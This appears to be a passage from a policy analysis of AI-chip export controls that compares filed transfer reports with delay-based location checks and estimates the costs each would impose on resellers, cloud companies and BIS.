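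Local police don't have this problem. Singapore's authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors could use Singapore's own fraud laws. An agreement with the host government could extend this kind of enforcement to missing reports. Such an agreement works even if C needs nothing from the United States, because C's government may still want new chips for other companies.

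The United States has already used that leverage in the Gulf. In November 2025, it approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to Fudan University, the UAE accepted security conditions that included removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. It also committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. Tracking resales would be a smaller commitment than these, though a government that wants fewer chips would have less reason to agree to it.

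When no agreement exists, BIS could instead pursue B, the third owner. Under the rule suggested earlier, B would have to produce the server or prove where it went. BIS could then reach the fourth owner through B, but only if B still exists and has something to lose.

### Foreign law and allied objections

A company can be subject to both the EAR and foreign law. Under BIS's regulations, complying with one doesn't excuse violating the other. BIS officials working abroad have more flexibility, because they must act consistently with the host country's laws only "to the extent possible".

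Secrecy laws can stop a company from sending BIS the names of its customers or owners. Data-localization laws restrict the transfer of certain information abroad or require companies to store it inside the country. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without the government's permission. A Chinese company that reported the location of its H200s to BIS might therefore break Chinese law.

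This could affect many chips. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If shipments resume, BIS should decide before the chips leave how it will get reports, because the buyers would have much less reason to negotiate afterwards.

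Blocking laws forbid companies from obeying certain foreign rules or requests. A 1968 French law restricts sending commercial information abroad for use as evidence. The European Union bars its companies from complying with listed US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but the list doesn't include US chip controls. Most allied countries could probably allow a report of serial numbers and addresses. Names would be harder to report, because European privacy law restricts sending personal data to other countries.

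The June 2026 amendment's instruction to take data-localization and privacy laws into account appears in the part about security mechanisms on chips, not in the separate power to keep a record. Congress should extend the instruction to that power. The department could then let an owner report to its own government if such laws prevented the owner from reporting to BIS.

Allies have resisted this kind of jurisdiction before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts, and the United States dropped the restrictions within months. A filing duty is much less intrusive than a ban on a major sale, but an allied government could still object if its companies had to reveal their computing capacity to the U.S. government.

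More recent US policy has mixed pressure with concessions. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* argues that the Biden administration could have used the foreign direct product rule to force Japanese and Dutch companies to follow its limits on chipmaking equipment, but seemed unwilling. In December 2024, the administration expanded the rule but exempted countries that adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In late 2026, Congress was considering the Match Act, which would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times lists the act in the Senate's defense bill.

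Even with allied consent, BIS would struggle to check reports in person. If each of its six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia visited two sites a week for 48 weeks a year, they would make 576 visits a year. If the registry listed 5,000 sites in the region, visiting each one once would take about nine years and leave the officers no time for work unrelated to chips.

### The licensing draft of March 2026

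The Trump administration briefly considered claiming much broader authority. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted rules requiring US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, whatever the destination. Officials might still change the draft substantially or shelve it, according to the article.

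Fudan University's account of the leaked draft describes three levels of review, based on the size of the project in Nvidia GB300 chips:

| Size of project | Reported treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A limited exemption |
| More than 1,000 chips | US approval before the company could seek an export license |
| More than 200,000 chips for one company | Security assurances from the host government and investment in US AI |

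The university expected the middle level to involve disclosing a data center's business model and customers and hosting visits by US officials. It also thought buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips might have to prove that they had been in business before October 2022. The university partly inferred these details from other US rules, so they are weaker evidence of the draft's contents than the levels themselves. The analysis is openly critical and warns that foreign data centers could become a US "enclave", which gives some idea of how Beijing might view a reporting duty.

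The government withdrew the draft on March 13, about a week after the leak. A White House official told Axios that it didn't reflect President Trump's position, and another described it as a very early set of ideas. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but criticized its global scope. He worried that the administration would use licenses to bargain with allies.

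The draft shows that some officials regarded worldwide control over AI chips as a serious option and saw a role for host governments in the largest projects. It doesn't show that the administration would support a transfer registry. A reporting duty would let companies sell without waiting for US approval, which answers much of Khan's objection. But the draft concentrated on large projects, while the earlier smuggling cases often involved small ones. All 800 H200s in the hypothetical lot would have fallen below its lowest threshold. The Malaysian shell company's 2,400 H100s probably would have too, because a GB300 is several times as powerful as an H100.

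### Registers run by other countries

A host country can avoid most of these legal problems by registering the chips located on its territory. Thailand, for example, can ask C what chips are in its data center without a foreign direct product rule. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that US allies often have no equivalent of that rule or of the Entity List, but can generally impose some controls on advanced chips. Malaysia's notice rule and its planned disclosures from data centers are early steps toward registration by host countries.

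| Who runs the register | Who could inspect C | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS, with Thailand's permission | One record from the factory onward | Little power over C |
| Each host country | Thai officials | Ordinary domestic law | Gaps between countries |
| International body | Its inspectors, if Thailand joins | Can compare both sides of a border | Members must agree on its purpose |

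Some governments may not want to look closely for smuggled chips, because data centers bring investment and a country that finds smuggled chips risks losing access to new ones. Smugglers would also move to whichever country had the weakest register. The United States could counter this by relaxing some license requirements for countries with good registers, much as it exempted countries with matching controls in 2024. The June 2026 amendment would let the department recommend more flexible export controls for chips with security mechanisms, and Congress could extend the idea to registration.

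An international register would suit Shavit's original aim of verifying limits on AI training. Governments could match reports of chips leaving one country with reports of them arriving in another, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. But China would have no reason to join a register designed to keep chips out of China. It might join one that verified rules that also bound the United States, but that register would depend on a treaty that doesn't exist.

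National registers could start sooner and share less data. In the invented example, BIS would give Malaysia the serial numbers of the 800 chips that arrived there. Malaysia would later confirm that 520 were still in the country, 40 had been scrapped, and 240 had left for Japan. Japan would confirm that the 240 had arrived. BIS would need customers' names only if the numbers didn't match. If Japan had no register, BIS would still know which 240 chips to ask about, and that the reseller should be able to produce them.

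## Filed reports compared with location checks on the chip

Location verification, which the Chip Security Act would require, gets its evidence from the chip instead of the owner. A filed report states who owns a chip, who has it and why it moved, but the filer may lie. A location check narrows down where the chip can be, and it works only if someone has switched the chip on, connected it and let it reply.

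### How a timed check works

GPS seems the obvious tool, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* They are also easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of doing so at as little as $200. The paper prefers a "delay-based" or "ping-based" check, which measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

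1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key, which the chip can use to sign messages without revealing it.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The number is new every time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
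5. The server calculates how far away the chip could be, given the time the reply took.
6. Other landmarks repeat the check. The chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 km a second, and they have to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign.

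A verifier could draw a smaller circle by assuming ordinary internet speeds. *AI compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example where a signal takes 0.03 ms to cover a kilometer, six times as long as the physical minimum in fiber. At that speed, a 6 ms round trip puts the chip within 100 km instead of 600 km. But a smuggler's chip on a fast private connection could reply in time from outside the smaller circle. IAPS warns about "dark fiber", spare cable that avoids the delays of ordinary internet traffic.

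The larger circle is safe against dark fiber, because a private cable can't carry signals faster than light travels in glass. A chain of radio links could be faster, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, but a 10 ms round trip would still limit the distance to about 1,500 km.

### Which borders a check can settle

Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on the border. The table gives approximate distances from four cities to the nearest point in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan.

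| Landmark server | Distance to China | Round trip that rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | Under 19 ms |
| Tokyo | 1,100 km | Under 11 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | Under 8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | Under 1.4 ms |

A 10 ms reply to the server in Kuala Lumpur shows that the chip isn't in China, but a 10 ms reply to the server in Bangkok doesn't, because the circle of possible locations includes part of Yunnan province. A chip in northern Thailand might miss the 8 ms limit even if it was where it should be, so the system would need another server nearby.

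Location checks are even harder in Vietnam, and C4ADS has traced restricted chips through it to China. A landmark would have to be in or near the same city as the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also says that location checks on users near restricted borders need unusually high accuracy, and suggests combining several kinds of network evidence.

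A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia whose traffic takes a long detour can reply as slowly as one in Shenzhen. An owner can also delay the reply on purpose, but this only enlarges the area where the chip could be, which may itself look suspicious. The check is therefore much better at showing that chips are outside China than at proving that they are in it.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Hoefer objects that smugglers can route location signals through proxy servers. This is a real problem for methods that rely on internet addresses. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at internet addresses in China. Lava cautioned that the chips could be elsewhere, with their traffic routed through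 China.

Timed checks are harder to fool with a proxy. If a chip in Hainan replied through a proxy in Kuala Lumpur, the signal would still have to travel to Hainan and back, which takes at least 19 ms in fiber.

### What each method misses

| | Filed report | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips | Can cover any chip with a serial number | Covers only chips that can sign a reply |
| Powered-off stock | Can list it | Gets no reply |
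| Sale without a move | Can show the new owner | Shows no change |
| Secret move to China | Smuggler doesn't file | Replies stop or arrive too late |
| Privacy | Reveals names, addresses and deals | Reveals an approximate place, if the software sends nothing else |
| Main security risk | Someone steals the register | Someone exploits the software, the connection or a landmark |
| Cost of deception | Low for a false form, higher with fake documents or accomplices | High if the smuggler must fake replies from many chips |

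Nvidia has developed its own location feature, which will be available first on its Blackwell chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company was still exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The H200s in the invented lot are Hopper chips. They could probably support timed checks, since a basic version has already worked on H100s, but their owners would have to install the software. A reporting rule could cover these H200s without any change to the chips.

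Storage is a more serious gap. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timed checks can't detect diversion between export and installation. Smugglers could exploit this by claiming that missing chips are in storage. The Supermicro allegations include a false claim of this kind, made to a US official about missing servers. BIS could require owners to connect new chips by a fixed date or let an inspector see them.

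A chip's location does not show who owns or uses it. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. A truthful report could show which.

A timed check needs little more than the chip's identity and the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects far more, including data on performance and power use. Nvidia has made the program that sends this data open source so that outsiders can inspect it. A mandatory check should send less to protect privacy, since a data center's power use can reveal how busy its customers are.

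China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems, a possibility Nvidia denies. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspicious even if voluntary tracking had good commercial uses.

Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) describes Nvidia's service as read-only, meaning it sends measurements without controlling the chips. That reduces the risk, but careless setup can still expose data. Lava found the B300s because their operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, where anyone could read the chips' model names and identifiers.

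To deceive a timed check, a smuggler would need to steal the chips' keys or take control of a landmark server. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by tiny differences in its hardware, so that a stolen key wouldn't be enough. The method recognized up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests, but those tests are weak evidence of how it would perform on a million chips.

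The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but calls them a cheap deterrent, especially for large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. A smuggler who is willing to attract suspicion can instead disconnect the chips from the landmark servers that check their location and keep using them in China.

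### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. SIA (2026) objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with industry experts and NIST, the US standards agency, before requiring anything.

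Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled its representatives answering his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

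Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral evidence. He does have relevant expertise, since he is a former particle physicist who designed computer chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. As early as May 2025, he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts the agency interviewed agreed.

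Nvidia's own products are better evidence than a recollection of a private conversation. TRT World reports an Nvidia official as saying that the location feature uses communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate where a chip is. Nvidia has also confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence can indicate which country a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's recent decision to make some overseas cloud companies verify its chips' locations also suggests that verification is feasible.

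Nvidia's location-tracking software may not work against smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that customers can choose whether to install it. An honest company might do so to monitor its own servers, but a smuggler wouldn't. Nvidia hasn't said whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

The strongest part of SIA's objection is therefore the word "untested", because nobody has published results from a large trial in which owners tried to cheat. "Infeasible" is much less convincing for a timed check that uses keys already in the chips, though it could be fair for more ambitious hardware, such as a chip that shuts down when someone tampers with it.

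US officials have already treated delay-based checks as usable. In 2025, BIS required applicants for one kind of foreign data center authorization to be able to verify that their chips hadn't left the country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named delay-based checks as a way to do this. The authorization was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS later abandoned, so the checks were never tested in practice under it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

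Cost doesn't seem to be a major obstacle. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chips' software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. If the system covered a million chips, even the highest server estimate would come to $12.50 a year per chip.

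In June 2026, six firms that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). Their experience is relevant, but a tracking mandate could also bring them customers.

Nvidia disputes the need for tracking as well. In October 2026, it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But that comparison covers only known cases, and Epoch AI estimates total diversion at roughly a third of that computing power.

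### Inspections, attestations and returned chips

The bill wouldn't require every company to use timed checks. According to Newsroom America, a company could also rely on signed attestations or inspections of its facilities.

Inspections suit data centers that keep their computers off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety cites these sites as a reason for allowing periodic audits. An inspector can also examine chips that are powered off and ask who operates them. But visits are expensive, and the chips may be moved the next day. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found timed checks more cost-effective. It recommends using them for most verification, supplemented by a small number of inspections.

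An attestation is another kind of filed report. It may be adequate for a large cloud company that keeps control of its chips and has a reputation to protect, but like any unverified statement, it may be false. BIS could make it more useful by asking for serial numbers, which the June 2026 House amendment doesn't require, and checking a random sample.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another way to check a sample of chips, one that isn't on the bill's list. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would verify the chips and return them. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time.

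Suppose a company has secretly diverted half of its 2,400 chips. If BIS requests five, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If the company has diverted only a tenth, the chance falls to about 41 percent, and BIS would need to request 29 chips to reach 95 percent. The method works on older chips and chips in storage, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake. The owner would also be without each requested chip for several days unless BIS lent it a replacement.

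### Combining reports and checks

A registry would make location checks more useful by giving BIS an expected result for each chip. When the reseller in the invented example moves 240 chips to Japan, it would report the new address and the date it plans to switch them on. The chips should reply quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur until the move, and to one in Tokyo in less than 11 ms afterwards. If they still replied to Kuala Lumpur in 5 ms, they couldn't be in Japan, because a round trip in fiber would take at least 53 ms.

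If a chip stopped replying to location checks and its holder hadn't reported a move, the holder would have to explain why it stopped.

| Case | Reports alone | Location checks alone | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers unplug 2,400 H100s in Malaysia | Record still shows the chips in Malaysia | Chips stop replying, for an unknown reason | Whole site goes silent without a reported move |
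| Company claims that diverted servers are in storage | Inventory lists them | No replies | Deadline for connecting or inspecting them passes |
| Reseller moves 240 chips to Japan | Record shows an unverified new address | Chips go silent, then reply from Japan | Replies match the reported move |
| Owner falsely reports chips as destroyed | Record closes | Chips may reply from a new site | Any reply contradicts the report |
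| Chinese company secretly takes over servers in the same data center | No report | No change in location | No warning |

The combined design cannot detect the secret handover in the last row, so BIS would need an inspection, an insider or financial records to discover it.

False alarms would be a bigger practical problem, because chips also stop responding when they break. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a million chips would produce 4,500 permanent failures a year, or about 12 a day. Power cuts, maintenance and network faults would cause many more temporary outages.

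BIS could let a holder explain a single silent chip in its monthly report, but require an explanation within a day when hundreds go silent together at one site. A smuggler could try to stay below the threshold by removing 10 chips a week, but moving 2,400 chips would then take more than four years. Ordinary failures would silence only about 11 of the 2,400 chips a year, compared with the smuggler's 520, so a yearly total would expose the scheme.

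In the case of the Malaysian shell company, the short reporting deadline would matter more than the location check. If the repair period in the committee's March 2026 text were 10 days, the H100s could be in China before anyone had to tell BIS. With a one-day deadline for a whole site, BIS could ask Malaysian customs to look for the shipment while it was still in the country.

The smugglers could gain time by reporting a false move, for example to a data center in Thailand, because BIS would then expect the chips to stop responding to location checks while in transit. To limit the delay, BIS could require a carrier's tracking number and a date by which the chips had to respond from Thailand. If the chips missed that date, BIS would have a false report to investigate, although the shell company might already have disappeared.

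Even a prompt alarm wouldn't stop the chips from working once they reached China. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its license before connecting. This could make smuggled chips much less valuable. But a fault in the licensing system could shut down a lawful data center, and a grace period long enough to prevent that would give smugglers the same amount of time to use their chips.

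## What reporting would cost lawful buyers and resellers

The cost of filing reports is harder to estimate than the cost of location checks, because it depends on how each company keeps records and how often it trades with strangers.

| Cost | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory system | Owners, lessees and resellers, mostly in the first year | Whether the company already records serial numbers |
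| Filing | Whoever must report | Number of filings and the time each takes |
| Checking a counterparty | Usually the seller | Number of new customers |
| Disclosure of business secrets | Both sides of a sale | Who can see the data |
| Lower resale value | Whoever owns the chips when the government announces the rule | How many buyers the rule puts off |
| The agency's own work | Taxpayers, unless BIS charges a fee | Number of filings and how many need follow-up |

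According to National Law Review, the monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. A small reseller's customer list may be its most valuable asset, and a supplier that obtained it could sell to those customers directly. Reporting to BIS is therefore safer for a reseller than letting the manufacturer audit its sales data, as Grunewald and Fist suggested.

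A lower resale value could cost more than all the paperwork. Suppose a large operator could sell 10,000 old chips for $5,000 each without a reporting rule, but buyers pay 5 percent less because they have to register them. The operator loses $2.5 million, or $250 per chip. The 5 percent is an assumption, and a documented history could raise the price by showing that a chip wasn't stolen. Prices might also fall because smugglers had stopped buying, but the government shouldn't try to prevent that loss.

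### What the Congressional Budget Office estimated

On May 1, 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, published its figures for the House version of the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447. It expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. The estimated total is $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

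CBO gives only an upper limit on the bill's cost to private companies. It has to say whether a bill's mandates would cost the private sector more than a legal threshold, $214 million in 2026, and it concluded that this bill's mandates would not.

CBO also left out the cost of meeting license conditions, including any security mechanism a license requires. It doesn't treat these conditions as mandates because exporters can't presume that BIS will approve a license. The only private mandate it counted falls on companies that make, sell or transfer AI chips but don't need a license. They would have to give the Commerce Department information when it asked, and CBO expects them to have that information readily available.

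The estimate is therefore of little use for estimating the cost of a duty to report every transfer. A reseller the department never contacted would pay nothing under the mandate CBO considered, but under a transfer rule it would have to report every sale. The threshold also covers only costs to people and companies in the United States, so it would exclude a Malaysian reseller's costs.

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) list of tasks for the ten employees also does not include building a registry. CBO (2026) estimated that modernizing BIS's computer systems under another bill, H.R. 4920, would cost $99 million, and some of that work could support a registry. CBO also estimated that hiring up to 25 experts and preparing reports under H.R. 7003 would cost $45 million through 2031.

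The June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to consult companies and analyze the potential costs of chip security mechanisms. Congress should ask for the same analysis of transfer reports.

### A simple estimate of filing costs

The yearly cost of filing is

transfers a year × hours per filing × hourly cost.

CBO's figure of $240,000 a year equals $120 an hour for 2,000 working hours. A clerk in Malaysia would cost less, and an American export lawyer would cost much more.

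PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026) summarizes an official estimate of the time spent on one group of existing BIS paperwork duties. About 2.2 million respondents spend a total of 97,456 hours, an average of 2.6 minutes each. A single response takes between five seconds and four hours. For the time per filing, the table below uses the average, the maximum and a middle value of 30 minutes, which is roughly what BIS has allowed for a license application in recent rules.

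The number of transfers is the least certain input. US approvals for Chinese buyers ran at about 1.8 million chips a year from December 2025 through May 2026, the period given in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. We assume that owners worldwide sell, lease or move 4 million controlled chips a year. The number of filings then depends on how many chips each transfer includes.

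| Volume | Chips per transfer | Transfers a year | Cost at 2.6 minutes | Cost at 30 minutes | Cost at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 5,000 | $26,000 | $300,000 | $2.4 million |
| Middle | 80 | 50,000 | $260,000 | $3 million | $24 million |
| High | 8 | 500,000 | $2.6 million | $30 million | $240 million |

The central estimate of the reporting cost is $3 million a year, or 75 cents per chip, and double that if both the seller and the buyer must report. An average of 2.6 minutes is probably too short for a report with serial numbers, since that average includes tasks that take a few seconds, while four hours seems too long for a routine sale.

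The highest figure is over 9,000 times the lowest, so the model can't predict the actual cost. But even $240 million a year is $60 per chip, or about 0.1 percent of the price of an H100 in the Malaysian shell company case. If companies in the United States paid all of it, the total would exceed CBO's threshold.

BIS would also have to process the filings. At five minutes each, 50,000 filings would take about two full-time employees and 500,000 would take about 21. The larger team would cost $5 million a year, roughly twice what CBO expects BIS to spend on the whole act. The team would need more time to follow up on mistakes.

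### Why small resellers pay more per chip

A large cloud company can spread its fixed costs over many more chips than a small reseller can. The next table compares the first-year costs of a cloud company that buys 100,000 chips with those of a reseller that sells 200. The system costs and numbers of filings are assumptions. Each filing takes half an hour, and each check on a new counterparty takes two working days, as assumed earlier for an ownership check.

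| First-year cost | Cloud company | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory system | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Filings, at $60 each | $12,000 for 200 | $1,500 for 25 |
| Counterparty checks, at $1,920 each | $38,400 for 20 | $19,200 for 10 |
| Total | $550,400 | $30,700 |
| Cost per chip | About $5.50 | About $154 |

The reseller pays 28 times as much per chip, mostly to check its customers. If it sells used chips for $10,000 each and keeps 5 percent, it makes $500 per chip, and these costs take almost a third of that. It could raise its prices, but it might then lose customers to sellers that ignore the rule.

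The November rule already requires some of this work, because exporters must document checks on a foreign data center's customers. Holland & Knight calls the rule as a whole "a significant new compliance burden". A transfer report would add less work for exporters that already make these checks than for a used-server dealer that has never made them.

BIS could reduce the burden by checking each buyer once, when the buyer opens an account, and letting every seller look up the result. If a buyer dealt with five resellers, one check costing $1,920 would replace five costing a total of $9,600. This would shift the cost from the resellers to BIS, and any mistake by BIS would mislead all five resellers.

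Small companies would also need someone to answer their questions, since few have an export lawyer. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry.

### Would buyers switch to other countries' chips?

Industry executives expect the proposed export bills to discourage overseas deals, especially if Congress makes chip tracking mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Trade groups warn that American companies would lose more of the world market to Chinese competitors. Former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) makes a similar appeal to protect the chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

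Filing costs alone are unlikely to drive buyers away, since they are tiny compared with the price of the chips. Distrust is a more plausible reason for them to leave. A foreign cloud company might not want the US government to know how much computing power it has, or might fear that a reporting duty would lead to stricter controls. But it could switch suppliers only if a Chinese manufacturer had enough comparable chips to sell abroad.

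Commercial satellites are the best-known precedent. In 1999, the United States began to license satellite exports as if they were weapons exports. European manufacturers then advertised satellites with no parts under those controls, and American companies lost market share. Congress allowed looser rules from 2013. The case shows that export controls can help foreign competitors, but satellite makers had to wait for licenses, whereas a company that only has to file a report can go ahead with the sale. Demand for satellites also fell after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, so the export rules may not explain all of the lost business.

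The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Chip Security Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. But Nvidia said in August that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centers was near zero, so the sales at risk are mostly in other countries. Nvidia has its own tracking requirement for some overseas cloud companies, and presumably doesn't expect it to drive many of them away. However, it adopted the requirement under heavy political pressure and could choose which companies to include.

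Records of canceled orders would be better evidence than predictions from companies that oppose the bills. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that affected companies consider responding. These companies could report how many hours they spend on compliance and which customers they have lost.

Supporters of reporting can reply that companies with traceable chips could get easier licensing in return. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), US-headquartered companies can already file reports instead of getting licenses in five countries. A report costs $60, while leaving $30 million in servers idle during a 30-day wait for a license would cost about $0.74 million on the earlier assumptions.

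However, this deal depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Malaysian reseller would still need a license even if it could account for every chip. The November rule also ended a separate authorization for preapproved data centers, although BIS's general program for approved end users remains. Foreign resellers would therefore benefit from good records only if BIS changed its policy. For example, BIS could let a reseller replace some license applications with reports after two yearly inventories without unexplained gaps. A smuggler could build a clean record before diverting chips, so the offer should cover only a limited number of chips and only sales to buyers that BIS has checked.

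### Exemptions, bulk filing and trusted owners

| Way to reduce the burden | What it saves | What BIS stops seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small transfers | All filing on small sales | Who has those chips |
| Bulk filing | Most of the time spent on separate forms | Recent transfers, until the next filing |
| Trusted-owner scheme | Routine reports by approved companies | Moves between those companies' own buildings |

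An exemption for small transfers would save the most paperwork. If 90 percent of the 4 million chips move in lots of 800 and the rest in single eight-chip servers, there would be 4,500 large transfers and 50,000 small ones. Exempting transfers of fewer than ten chips would remove 92 percent of the filings and leave only 10 percent of the chips unreported.

But that 10 percent is 400,000 chips a year, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025, which averages about 233,000 a year. The exemption would save $3 million, or $7.50 for each chip that BIS could no longer track. That saving seems too small to justify the exemption, because smugglers could split their orders to stay below the limit.

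Bulk filing loses much less information. A reseller that makes ten sales a month would spend $7,200 a year on separate half-hour reports. Monthly spreadsheets that took an hour each would cost $1,440 a year. But the November rule's deadline is the first business day of the following month, so BIS might not learn of a December 1 sale until January 4. By then, a buyer like the Malaysian shell company could have shipped the chips to China. Weekly spreadsheets that took half an hour each would cost $3,120 a year and cut the delay to about a week.

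A report can also be quick to file because it omits important information. The November reports include the product, quantity and transaction date, but National Law Review's list of required fields doesn't mention serial numbers. Without them, BIS can't tell whether the 80 chips a company resells in June came from the 800 it received in January. Adding serial numbers should take little extra time if the seller can upload them from its packing list.

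A trusted-owner scheme would give the most help to the companies that need it least. The cloud company in the example spends only $12,000 a year on filings, so excusing it from all of them would save 12 cents per chip. If the exemption covered sales, the company could resell its old chips without a record. BIS could safely excuse trusted companies from reporting routine moves within one country if they still counted their chips every year and reported each sale, lease, loss or export. Faster licensing would be worth far more to these companies than fewer reports.
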